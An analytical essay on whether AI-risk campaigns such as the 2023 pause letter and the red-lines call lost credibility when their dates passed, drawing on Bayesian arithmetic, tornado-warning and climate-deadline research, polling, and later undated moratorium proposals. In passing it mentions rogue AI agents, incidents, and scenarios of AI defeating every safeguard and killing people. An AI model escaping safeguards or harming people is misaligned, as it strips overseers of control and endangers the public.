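Several advocates answer that their case never depended on an early date. Stuart Russell told an interviewer for Obsolete that it "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner argued that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, many people should already be working on the problem. In a 2025 blog post, she recalled that a writer in 2016 had needed 8,500 words to justify putting the chance of advanced AI by 2036 above 10%. Expecting AGI in 2040 would have seemed alarmist in 2016, though it may seem relaxed now.

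This is a good reply for anyone who argued that way from the start, but it is less helpful to a campaign that gave an early date as its reason for urgency, as the red-lines organisers partly did.

Others dispute the record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, who did so only slightly. Todd had a stake in the answer, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but admitted that some of the forecasts in that argument had also been too slow. However, all these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do. They can't vindicate anyone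 who predicted a catastrophe, because a more capable AI won't necessarily get out of control.

### How much should a miss count?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work this out. Suppose you think a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. New technology is hard to predict, so a reliable source's dated forecasts fail half the time, while an unreliable source's fail 90% of the time. One of the source's forecasts then fails. The chance that the source is reliable is now

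(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36%.

A missed date is a reason to trust the source less, but not to dismiss it. If the forecast had come true, the chance that the source is reliable would have risen to 83%, because unreliable sources seldom forecast correctly.

Now suppose the source made a demand, and that powerful companies or governments would ignore such a demand 95% of the time whoever made it. When they ignore it, the calculation is

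(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 50%.

You have learned nothing about the source. What matters is the difference between the two failure rates, however high both of them are.

Hardly any of the pause letter signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from had expected a pause, so people learned little about the organisers when the laboratories carried on.

Perhaps a campaign with good judgement would have asked for something more achievable. If a reliable source's demands go unmet 80% of the time and an unreliable source's 95% of the time, one unmet demand lowers the chance that a source is reliable from 50% to 46%, and a second lowers it to 41%. But the same consensus rule was an obstacle to meeting both dates for an autonomous-weapons treaty, so the second failure is weaker evidence of poor judgement than this calculation suggests.

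An unmet demand can show poor political judgement, but it is much weaker evidence about the technology. People who use a missed date to dismiss the danger itself are usually confusing a campaign's political judgement with the risk it warns about.

### When should an unmet demand cost trust?

An unmet demand should count against a campaign that predicted success. If the organisers had said governments would sign a treaty by December, that would have been a forecast, and the first calculation would apply. In 2018 the campaigner Peter Asaro called regulation of autonomous weapons inevitable, but he gave no date, so the missed 2019 target didn't prove him wrong. It is hard to give him much credit for that, because a prediction without a date is almost impossible to disprove.

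A campaign should also lose some trust if it said that acting after the date would be too late and then carries on as before. In the climate movement, for example, seven prominent figures wrote in *Nature* in 2017 that the temperature goals of the Paris agreement would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) returned to the essay when those three years were up and asked, "Now what?" Anyone who repeats such a demand unchanged after the date has to explain whether the original claim was exaggerated or the goal is now out of reach.

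Max Tegmark risked contradicting himself in 2023 if, as a listener reported, he called a global pause the only chance to make the necessary changes. His institute later asked for audits and licences instead, which implied that there were other chances. The red-lines organisers were more careful, saying that waiting beyond 2026 "could" leave less room for effective action, so they can keep asking in January 2027 without contradicting themselves. It would be harder for them to defend moving the date to 2027 and giving the same reasons for it.

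### Warnings that can only be seen to fail

Rode and Fischbeck (2021) write in *Apocalypse now?*, a study of climate forecasts, that apocalyptic forecasts have no earlier cases to compare with and are "observed only in their failure". If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster, so good and bad forecasters of extinction both have visible records made up entirely of misses.

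In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejected the scenario but accepted that people inside the companies believe it.

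Suppose you give equal weight to Hubinger's estimate of the risk, taken as exactly 10%, and a sceptic's estimate of zero. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the weight on Hubinger's estimate should fall from 50% to about 47%. Survival would be only weak evidence against his view, because he thought it the most likely outcome. It wouldn't support his view either, and people may reasonably object that the warning is hard to test because so little could refute it.

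Shorter deadlines are better tests. According to wennerberg, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20% chance AI would make normal life impossible within a year.

| What happens | Chance of this if the source is right or reliable | Chance if not | Trust afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dated forecast fails | 50% | 90% | 36% |
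| A demand goes unmet, as everyone expected | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| A demand goes unmet, though a reliable source would have asked for something more achievable | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Humanity survives a decade with a forecast 10% risk of extinction | 90% | 100% | 47% |
| Life stays normal through a year with a forecast 20% risk of disaster | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| Life stays normal through five such years in a row | 33% | 100% | 25% |

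The last row best supports the crying-wolf argument. One year without the predicted event should change few minds, but someone who repeats the same warning every year without it coming true will slowly and deservedly lose people's trust.

*When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) distinguishes predicting dangerous AI by 2030 from predicting that, by then, people will have deployed it and it will have defeated every safeguard and killed everyone. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the forecaster may have been wrong about only one of these steps. The public will struggle to tell which one unless the forecaster set out the assumptions beforehand and said what would change the estimate.

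### What tornado warnings suggest

People may not follow Bayes' rule. Much of the research on how they respond to false alarms concerns tornado warnings in the United States, where about three in four warnings are false alarms. Forecasters track this share, which they call the false-alarm ratio.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal. They counted casualties but did not observe who took shelter, so they could only infer that people had stopped heeding the warnings.

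Most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no false-alarm effect. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, tried to measure behaviour more directly by telephoning 804 people within about a month of 17 storms or warnings and asking what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm ratio helped to predict whether people took protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. People therefore seem to have responded to a record they couldn't describe. Only 11% of the households sampled responded, and women and older people were overrepresented, so the numbers are rough.

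Trainor and colleagues also asked people what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and some of them spoke of being lied to. People who gave the second definition tended to think false alarms were more common, though the correlation was weak. People will probably split in a similar way when an AI campaign's date passes, with some thinking the campaigners made a reasonable judgement and others thinking they made the date up. A campaign can influence that by explaining its reasons in advance.

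A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in people's counties did not predict whether they took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones. The average ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. Because nearly all the counties had poor records, the study may not show how people would respond to a good one.

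Even a firm finding about tornado warnings would apply only loosely to AI. The same weather service issues tornado warnings year after year, and heeding one takes a few minutes in the basement. AI warnings come from many groups that disagree with each other, and acting on them means supporting laws that could cost companies a great deal. The weather service doesn't announce its false alarms, whereas journalists returned to the pause letter when its six months were up, and the letter's opponents had good reason to remind people of it. AI campaigns may therefore lose more trust from a single miss. But they have also had far fewer misses, and most people have never heard of most of their dates.

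### Why good advice can produce many false alarms

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied the question in a laboratory. They had 354 psychology students play the role of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students received advice on when to salt, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

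On average, salting pays whenever the chance of frost is above $1,000 / $5,000, or 20%. A company that follows this rule will often salt on nights that turn out mild. The best advice in the experiment led to 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations, a rate of 64%. More generally, a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above C / L. When the possible loss is much larger than the cost of the precaution, most of a sensible adviser's warnings will be false alarms.

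AI campaigners could use this argument to defend a long list of dates on which nothing happened. But they would need to show that their precautions would do much less harm than the danger itself, and that the danger is likely enough to justify them. Andrew Ng and others who opposed the pause letter doubted both claims.

The students did not fully accept the logic. When the advice gave nine more false alarms, for a total of 38 in 56 recommendations (68%), they trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, according to the Society for Risk Analysis's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). The effect was moderate, but advice slightly less prone to false alarms than the best rule did not significantly improve compliance. Telling students the probability of frost helped more, making them more likely to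 follow the advice and better at deciding.

The students made dozens of decisions and saw the temperature after each one, so they could learn how good the probabilities were. People cannot test forecasts about superintelligence repeatedly in this way. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that a campaign would lose less trust over a missed date if it had said "perhaps one chance in five by 2028" rather than "by 2028". In a briefing on false alarms, the UCL Warning Research Centre similarly advises that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the warning and whoever issues it.

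### Climate deadlines

The climate movement is a closer parallel than the weather because it also uses dates to try to move governments. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, and campaigners and politicians turned it into a fixed deadline for action. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues that this rhetoric is dangerous and that the IPCC should take responsibility for its report and openly challenge the deadline's credibility.

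Mike Hulme, who wrote the commentary with Asayama and colleagues, later told Grist that the 1.5°C goal had always been impossible, or very nearly so, and he has argued that advocates should stop chasing one deadline after another to build enthusiasm. This is expert opinion about how deadlines affect an audience, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the AI red-lines campaign is similar, because its organisers used a range of expert forecasts to support a single date. The researchers who make such forecasts are well placed to say publicly that the danger doesn't begin on 1 January.

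However, campaigners who are open about uncertainty may get less attention. Among the climate forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck reviewed, those that mentioned uncertainty were less visible online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did, which may help explain why journalists quote non-scientists so much. The study measured visibility, not belief, and confident forecasts may have spread for other reasons, such as a famous author. But *AI 2027* fits the pattern, since many readers remembered the year in its title and not its authors' later medians.

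## Did AI advocates lose credibility?

Research on tornado warnings and climate deadlines can't settle whether AI campaigners lost trust, so this section looks at what happened after their own dates. If the public lost trust, polls that repeat the same question should show less worry about AI after September 2023, when the pause letter's six months ran out, or after August 2025, when talk of an AI slowdown spread. If other audiences did, officials would have stopped inviting signatories to testify or giving them advisory posts, researchers would have refused to sign the next appeal, and people at AI companies would have avoided the campaigners.

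The polls are an indirect guide to advocates' credibility, because most of them measure concern about AI, not trust in the people who warn about it. Someone can worry about AI because a chatbot has taken over part of their job, without having heard of the Future of Life Institute. Pollsters also keep changing their questions, and Our World in Data, a research site, notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare.

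### Did the public worry less after the dates?

Four pollsters have each asked Americans the same question about AI often enough to compare answers over time. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks the share who think AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks workers whether they fear AI may make their job obsolete.

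| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (August) | 51% (August) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (November–December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
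| Quinnipiac: workers very or somewhat concerned about their own job | 24% (May) | – | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |

Pew ran surveys before and after both dates. It finished the 2023 survey about seven weeks before the pause letter's six months ended, and the 2025 survey about seven weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5. Concern hardly changed across either date. It had jumped earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The pause letter came out during those months, but so did most of the early news about ChatGPT, so it is impossible to say how much of the jump the letter caused.

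YouGov's question is closer to what the campaigners warned about, and its figures did fall. Two months after the six months ended, YouGov (2023) found that 43% of adults were concerned about extinction, slightly fewer than in April. MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported that the share was down to 36% by the end of 2024. Gallup's figure also fell, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

The fall in YouGov's series is the best evidence in the polls for a crying-wolf effect. In 2023 people heard that AI might end humanity, nothing of the kind happened, and a year and a half later fewer of them were worried. But most of the fall came more than two months after the pause date, and people may simply have got used to chatbots. The fall also didn't last, as YouGov found concern back at 43% in June 2025. If people had learned from the missed pause to ignore the campaigners, it is hard to see why they would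 have become more worried again that spring, when there was still no pause.

Answers to this question are also rather imprecise. In April 2023, for example, a quarter of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race.

There is no sign of a general loss of credibility after August 2025. Gallup's figure rose by eight points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, and Pew's by two, which could be chance. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, it was 45% in 2023 and stayed at about that level. The White House's attacks on "doomers" may have kept conservatives' concern from rising, but they don't seem to have reduced it below its 2023 level.

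Pew's steady total also combines two large shifts in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Some in the older group may have grown tired of warnings, but the share fell by a few points every year, with no sudden drop after either date.

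### Does the public still want AI to slow down?

The pause letter's own request was popular at first. Early in April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling them about the letter and its fears. The result was 69% in favour and 13% against. YouGov then tried three wordings on a smaller sample:

- A bare question with no arguments got 57% support and 22% opposition.
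- The original wording got 61% support and 19% opposition.
- A version that added the critics' case, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research, got 60% support and 20% opposition.

Hearing the critics' case barely changed support, so that support did not depend on people having heard only one side. But two polls using the original wording in the same month produced results eight points apart. Their samples and earlier questions differed, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences between pollsters.

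The main polls of September 2026 asked about the pace of AI, but none repeated the six-month question, so it is unknown whether support for that request rose or fell. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, of which 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not to stop it.

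In August 2023, a month before the pause date, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023). An advocacy group commissioned that poll and its wording was different, so the figures don't form a trend, but they make it unlikely that the public turned against slowing AI because one attempt had failed.

### Do people trust those who warn them?

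Nobody seems to have measured AI advocates' credibility over time. The published polls measure trust in companies, politicians and AI itself, but none of those described here covers the Future of Life Institute, the red-lines organisers or AI safety campaigners in general. A fall in their credibility could therefore have gone unrecorded.

The closest measure is of trust in AI company leaders, who also warn about AI. Quinnipiac found that only 24% of Americans have a lot of trust or some trust in them. Yet a Politico poll from the same month found that most Americans accept the leaders' warnings that AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). If both polls are right, many people believe warnings from leaders they don't trust. Perhaps the warnings are more convincing because the executives are warning about their own products. Widespread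 concern about AI doesn't prove that people trust the campaigners.

The polls are also too imprecise to detect a small loss of credibility. Pew's 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a change between two surveys of that size has to reach about 2.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If 5% of adults knew about the six-month date and a quarter of them stopped worrying when it passed, the share of adults who worry about AI would fall by only 1.25 points, which is too little for Pew to detect.

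### Did officials stop listening?

Governments continued to consult and appoint people who had signed the pause letter. Gary Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell followed in July. In June the British government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor whom Marcus names among the signatories, to chair its new AI taskforce.

The appointments continued after the six months ended. In October 2023 António Guterres named Jaan Tallinn, a signatory who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, to the UN's advisory body on AI. In November the British government asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists him as the report's chair.

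Some of Marcus's ideas also reached a bill. He wrote that the proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal looked a lot like his testimony, with transparency rules, audits and licences similar to those for new medicines. But he complained that the press largely overlooked it because Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed-door meeting on AI the next day.

Governments might have appointed these people anyway. Bengio is one of the most cited scientists alive, and the British government would have had reason to ask him even if he had never signed the letter. So the appointments are weak evidence that the letter raised anyone's standing, but good evidence that signing it didn't disqualify people, even after the laboratories had ignored it.

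Advocates did lose some opportunities to influence policy in 2025, mostly in Washington. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the administration removed "safety" from the name of the US government's AI Safety Institute. The British government had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute.

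The missed pause is a poor explanation for the American changes. They followed a change of president, and the Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, saying it held back innovation. When David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan attacked AI campaigners from inside the government that August, they cited predictions about fast-improving AI and didn't mention the pause. The six months had also run out on the same day for every government, yet more than 20 governments moved towards the campaigners' position in September 2026 while the United States moved away. That would be odd if the missed date had damaged the campaigners' credibility with officials.

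### Did researchers and company staff keep their distance?

Several of the best-known signatories of the 2023 pause letter also signed the 2025 red-lines call, including Bengio, Russell, Marcus, Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield. Marcus had mildly regretted signing the first letter because people misread it, not because its date had passed, and he went on to sign another demand with a date in it.

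The red-lines call also attracted people who had not backed the pause. Geoffrey Hinton, who did not sign the pause letter in 2023, signed the red-lines call in 2025. So did Brando Benifei, one of the European legislators who had shared the pause letter's concern without endorsing its request.

Support among company staff became more visible too. The 2023 list of prominent signatories had nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas the red-lines list has senior people from both, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. It also has Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, who invented an influential method for generating images.

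The red-lines call was much easier for AI lab employees to sign than the pause letter. The pause letter asked their employers to stop work immediately, while the red-lines call asks governments to agree on international rules, which a chief scientist can support without telling colleagues to stop their work.

The lists also can't show who left. Tens of thousands of people signed in 2023, and the red-lines organisers invite only people of significant standing, so most of the earlier signatories could not sign again. Some of them may have decided that open letters are a waste of time.

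Reid Hoffman told Axios that the letter had hurt its organisers' standing with developers. He objected to their attitude, not the missed date. He thought they were claiming that only they truly cared about humanity, and he could have made the same complaint if every laboratory had paused. Hoffman had co-founded an AI company, so he was well placed to hear what developers thought, but hardly a neutral judge of it.

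### Company heads who want to slow down

By 2026, some people the pause letter had failed to persuade were asking for something similar. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of companies developing frontier AI are calling for a slowdown so that government regulation can catch up. Trump has resisted this because he worries it would give China an advantage.

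This is hard to reconcile with the view that the campaigners had become an embarrassment, since an executive who thought so would have avoided adopting their main request. Still, the companies may have reached the same position on their own. They see their own models before anyone else does, and some of those models had caused public incidents. A rule that slows everyone down also does less harm to a company in the lead than to one trying to catch up, and a company that expects the president to refuse a slowdown risks little by supporting it.

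On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

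The lawsuit could make the 2023 request harder to repeat. The pause letter asked competing companies to stop the same kind of work at the same time, and the Future of Life Institute hoped they would do so through a joint public commitment. If a court accepts the subscribers' argument, companies could be liable for making such a commitment. Obeying a government order, the letter's fallback, would be much less risky. Campaigners who want companies to slow down together now have a legal as well as a practical reason to go to governments first.

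### How often do opponents bring up the missed pause?

Opponents seem to use missed deadlines against AI advocates surprisingly rarely. The clearest examples are articles that Axios and Gizmodo ran in September 2023, but those were anniversary reviews by journalists.

Prominent opponents such as Krishnan and Sacks have preferred to attack forecasts. People who questioned Elon Musk's sincerity pointed out that he had started a rival company, which would have looked just as bad if others had paused.

 

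People who questioned Elon Musk's sincerity pointed to his starting a rival company, which would have looked just as bad if others had paused.

The letter warned of profound risks but never predicted a disaster within six months. That makes it easy to answer an opponent who argues that the laboratories carried on and civilisation was still there six months later. Such an opponent would also remind the audience that the companies had refused even a short pause, which most Americans supported at the time. Opponents can more easily attack a forecast with a year in its title.

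### What else could have moved opinion?

Even if the campaigners' standing had suffered, other events could have hidden the damage by making people more worried about AI.

Faster AI progress is one possible explanation for the growing concern. In April 2023, 63% of people who had used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who had never used them. Concern might therefore grow without campaigning as AI improves and more people use it. But younger adults were also twice as likely to be worried as those over 65, so age may explain part of the gap. The timing also fits only loosely, because the share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, before the big improvements of that winter.

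The incidents of 2026 were heavily publicized, and the CBS, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls all appeared within three weeks of each other, soon after warnings about rogue AI agents. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a figure that may partly reflect that month's news. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, little changed from March. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%).

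Job fears fit the recent figures better. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys, and general concern about AI rose most in this age group. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers worried about their own job rose from 21% to 30% in under a year. Job fears can't explain the rise in concern about extinction in early 2025, though, because in June 2025 31% of workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, down from 48% in August 2024.

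Political money probably affected officials more than the public. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. A politician who later avoided AI campaigners might have been worried about the next election rather than a deadline that passed in 2023. Party loyalty also matters. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

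### What a comparison group would add

The polls cannot separate these causes, because everyone in the country lived through all of them. Concern about AI held up after the proposed pause did not happen, but it might have risen further if the Future of Life Institute had asked from the start for audits and licences instead of a six-month pause.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 is a rough comparison for the pause letter, because it concerned the same danger but set no date. If setting a date damaged credibility, people who signed only the letter should have lost more invitations, appointments and press coverage than people who signed only the statement. Someone could count these losses, but the result would be hard to interpret, because many people signed both and those who signed only one probably differed in other ways.

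An experiment would give cleaner evidence. A pollster could tell half the participants that a group had asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and that companies had ignored it, tell the other half only that the group wanted companies to slow down, and then ask everyone how far they trust the group's warnings. Random assignment would make the two halves alike in their politics, their job fears and the news they had seen. Pollsters could also ask about trust in the organisers of the red-lines campaign before its date of 31 December, which has not yet passed, and again in January. Nobody made that comparison in 2023. They would also need to ask about a similar campaign without a date, in case trust in all such campaigns changes over the new year.

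## Is it better to ask for a condition than a date?

Since October 2025, several campaigns have demanded a halt to some kinds of AI work without naming a date. Most instead state what must happen before the work can resume. This avoids a missed deadline, but some of the conditions are so vague that people could argue for years about whether anyone had met them.

### What do the undated calls say?

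The best-known demand tied to conditions is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that governments would keep at least until there is both "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". It has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of which came through the campaign group Ekō.

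A coalition repeated the demand in slightly different words in March 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Faith groups, conservative media voices, trade unions and progressive organisations drafted it at several workshops, according to Hardin (2026), in *Statement of shared principles on AI*. The 2025 statement treats its two conditions as a minimum, so governments could keep the ban even after both were met. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence "until" there is consensus and buy-in, which implies that the ban would then end. It also requires scientists to agree only that safe development "can" happen, not that it "will". A scientist might believe that a careful company could build superintelligence safely, but not expect the actual companies to be careful. But the signatories endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles, so the change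 in wording may not have been deliberate.

The call for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI came out on 29 September 2026, with more than 60 organisations and experts behind it. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of advanced or autonomous models with the "potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans", and to begin negotiating a binding international agreement. They want the moratorium to last until five conditions are met:

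- Independent assessors certify models before release, against internationally agreed standards that cover containment and shutdown.
- Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and what they spend on development and safety.
- Companies have to prevent human-rights and environmental harm, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including some kinds of recursive self-improvement.
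- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on any system whose training took 10²⁵ or more operations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*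 (Cappelletti, 2026).

| Call | What would stop | When it could resume | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | None |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | None |
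| Civil-society moratorium call, September 2026 | Development, deployment, financing and sale of frontier AI | After five sets of safeguards are in place | "Immediate" start; no end date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Never | None |
| The same bill's pause | Work on advanced AI | When a new department has staff and rules | Immediate start; no end date |

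The 2025 statement's introduction mentions the "coming decade", but only to describe when companies hope to build superintelligence. The moratorium call is closer to a dated demand, because it uses "immediate" as the pause letter did. Governments had not imposed a worldwide moratorium 68 days later, so that part of the request is already unmet. Neither the three calls nor the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a date for reviewing the restrictions.

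None of the organisers seems to have explained why they left out a date. The Future of Life Institute comes closest, saying its statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A campaign can do that without a deadline. The institute may also have learned from the pause letter, but that is a guess.

### Who decides whether a condition has been met?

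The 2025 statement doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a "broad consensus", or which scientists count. If the people who build AI were asked, companies could influence the answer by choosing whom they hire. If all scientists were asked, most would know little about the subject. Researchers may also be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying something close to it. The prohibition would allow research on weaker systems, but nobody knows how much that would reveal about stronger ones.

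Public buy-in is easier to measure, but the statement sets no threshold for it. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. A later poll, on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, found 69% in favour of a ban until the two conditions are met and 9% against. These polls suggest there is no buy-in now, but they don't settle whether 55% support for building superintelligence would be enough, or whether the views of people outside the United States would count.

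This vagueness favours the ban, which stays in place as long as people are still arguing. Supporters can defend this by saying that developers should have to prove their case, as drug companies do. But a drug company knows which trials it has to run, while a developer facing the 2025 statement would not know what evidence would be enough and might reasonably regard the ban as permanent.

The moratorium call is more concrete, since four of its five conditions are mostly laws that governments could pass. The certification rule is harder to satisfy because it needs internationally agreed standards, and the red-lines campaign shows how slowly governments agree on those. The signatories also don't say how many countries would have to pass the laws before a worldwide moratorium could end.

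The US bill would replace the campaigners' date with a condition for ending the pause that the government largely controls. A president could lengthen the pause by leaving the department's posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

Another bill, which Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026, has a condition that anyone could check. It would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Courts could not decide that a lesser AI law had ended the moratorium by accident. But Congress can repeal any law it has passed, so the bill would differ little from an ordinary ban with no end date.

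### How would a trigger work?

All these calls would stop the work now and let it resume later. With a trigger, work continues until a specified capability is measured, and then a stated duty begins. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, because a pause would then stay in place, whereas work under a trigger would continue. This may be why AI companies have written triggers into their own policies. METR found that these policies commonly include conditions for halting deployment or development if a dangerous capability appears before the company has adequate safeguards.

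The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also contains triggers, which are six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The act would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside the company that built it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

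To apply this condition, the new department would have to find out how much a system speeds up research. The nearest existing example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times. That figure is consistent with raising an overall speed-up of 2 to the power of 0.8, to reflect AI's 80% share of the acceleration (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). For METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 (1.3^0.8) and 2.4 (3^0.8).

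If the department decided that "greatly" meant at least 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic would have to stop under METR's central estimate but not under the low end of its range. Anthropic could argue for a different baseline, or attribute more of the improvement to extra computing power or better training methods. It could also point out that Google DeepMind, where AI writes most of the production code, reported no significant speed-up that October.

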